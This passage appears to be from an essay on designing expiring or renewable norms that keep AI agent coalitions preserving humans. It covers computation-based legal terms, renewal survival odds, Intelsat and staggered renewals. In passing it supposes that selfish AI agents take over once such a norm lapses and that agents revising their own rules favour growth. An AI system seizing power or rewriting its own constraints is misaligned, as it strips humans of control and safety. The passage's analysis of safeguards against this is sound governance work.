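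MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term in computation instead of calendar time. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of today's computation would last only a little over three years. Such a short term might suit rules for fast-changing AI systems, but human legislatures would struggle to review laws so often.

A temporary norm might disappear. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, a norm that comes up for renewal every 20 years has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. With Intelsat, a failed renewal would have meant renegotiating a satellite network. But if the human-preserving norm lapses, selfish agents could take over before anyone restores it, and norm enforcers almost never regain a lost majority.

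In Chassang's simulation, sharing rules often eroded by becoming conditional, but conditional enforcers kept sharing the longest, which gives reasons both to worry about flexible norms and to want them. The important questions seem to be who can change the rule and what happens if they do nothing.

One compromise would be to let the coalition's powers expire, along with the details of the norm, such as the share that humans receive and the protections that AI systems get. The basic duty to keep humans alive would continue until humans deliberately changed it. This would still bind future generations to some extent, but they would be alive and able to object.

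Staggered renewal dates would also help. If a norm takes half of output, its enforcers need to stay above two thirds of the population. If all their commitments expired on the same day, one failed vote could put them below that. If four equal groups renewed in different years, a single failure would leave 75 per cent enforcing. Humans would have to hold the votes, since agents that revise their own rules tend to favour growth. The agents would also have to accept the results, so willingness to accept human revisions would need to be one of the rules they check in each other.
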